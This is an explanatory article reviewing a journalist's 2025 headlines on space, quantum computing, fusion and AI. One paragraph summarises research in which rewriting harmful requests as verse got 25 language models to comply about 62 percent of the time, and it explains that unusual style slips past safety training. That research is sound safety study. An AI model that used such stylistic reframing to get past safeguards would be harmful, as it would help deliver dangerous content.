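The media database Prowly lists Knapp as a senior editor and shows 11 of his headlines, which mention events from the autumn of 2025. Ten are from issues of The Prototype. The other is from a business story about AST SpaceMobile, a satellite company whose shares rose 9 percent after it announced a deal with Verizon. According to the story, the founder's fortune had doubled in 30 days. Space was already one of Knapp's favorite subjects in 2012, when he wrote about a LEGO shuttle.

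Quantum computing also appears in both periods, with more careful wording in the later headlines. In 2012 IBM "paves the way", whereas in October 2025 Google and IonQ "claimed" milestones, which leaves room for doubt. The same issue covered a retinal implant that restores eyesight. Other issues that autumn covered a way to triple wheat production and a startup that grows metal on farms, presumably by harvesting plants that draw it out of the soil.

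### Writing about AI in 2025

AI appears in six of those ten issues and in the headlines of three. Knapp wrote mostly about its uses, including a startup tracking pathogens, people learning new languages, and Google DeepMind working on fusion power. DeepMind had just announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which was building an experimental reactor in Massachusetts. They planned to simulate the superheated gas inside the reactor, search the simulations for the settings that would yield the most energy, and train an AI system to control the gas in real time. Knapp's headline described DeepMind as using AI "to build a better fusion reactor", which was a slight overstatement because the reactor was already under construction and the work was mainly about how to run it.

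He also covered the weaknesses of AI models. In one issue he looked at why they struggle with finance. Another, headlined "Attackers Can Use Poetry To Derail AI Safeguards", appeared soon after researchers in Italy had tested the idea on 25 language models. They rewrote harmful requests as verse, and the models complied with the hand-written poems about 62 percent of the time, far more often than with the same kinds of request in prose. This is probably because safety training teaches models to recognize dangerous requests partly by their usual wording, so an unusual style gets past it. The experiment showed that the attack works under test conditions, which is all that Knapp's headline claims. It did not show that criminals were using it.

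The third AI headline was "AI Companies Are Facing A Potential $800 Billion Shortfall". The number matches a forecast that the consulting firm Bain & Company had published that September. Bain estimated that by 2030 the industry would need about $2 trillion in annual revenue to pay for the computing power it was expected to need, and would fall some $800 billion short. Such a forecast depends heavily on assumptions about demand and chip prices, and a moderate change in either would move the gap by hundreds of billions of dollars. Knapp's headline included the word "potential" but did not name Bain, so a reader skimming it could easily have mistaken the projection for his own finding.
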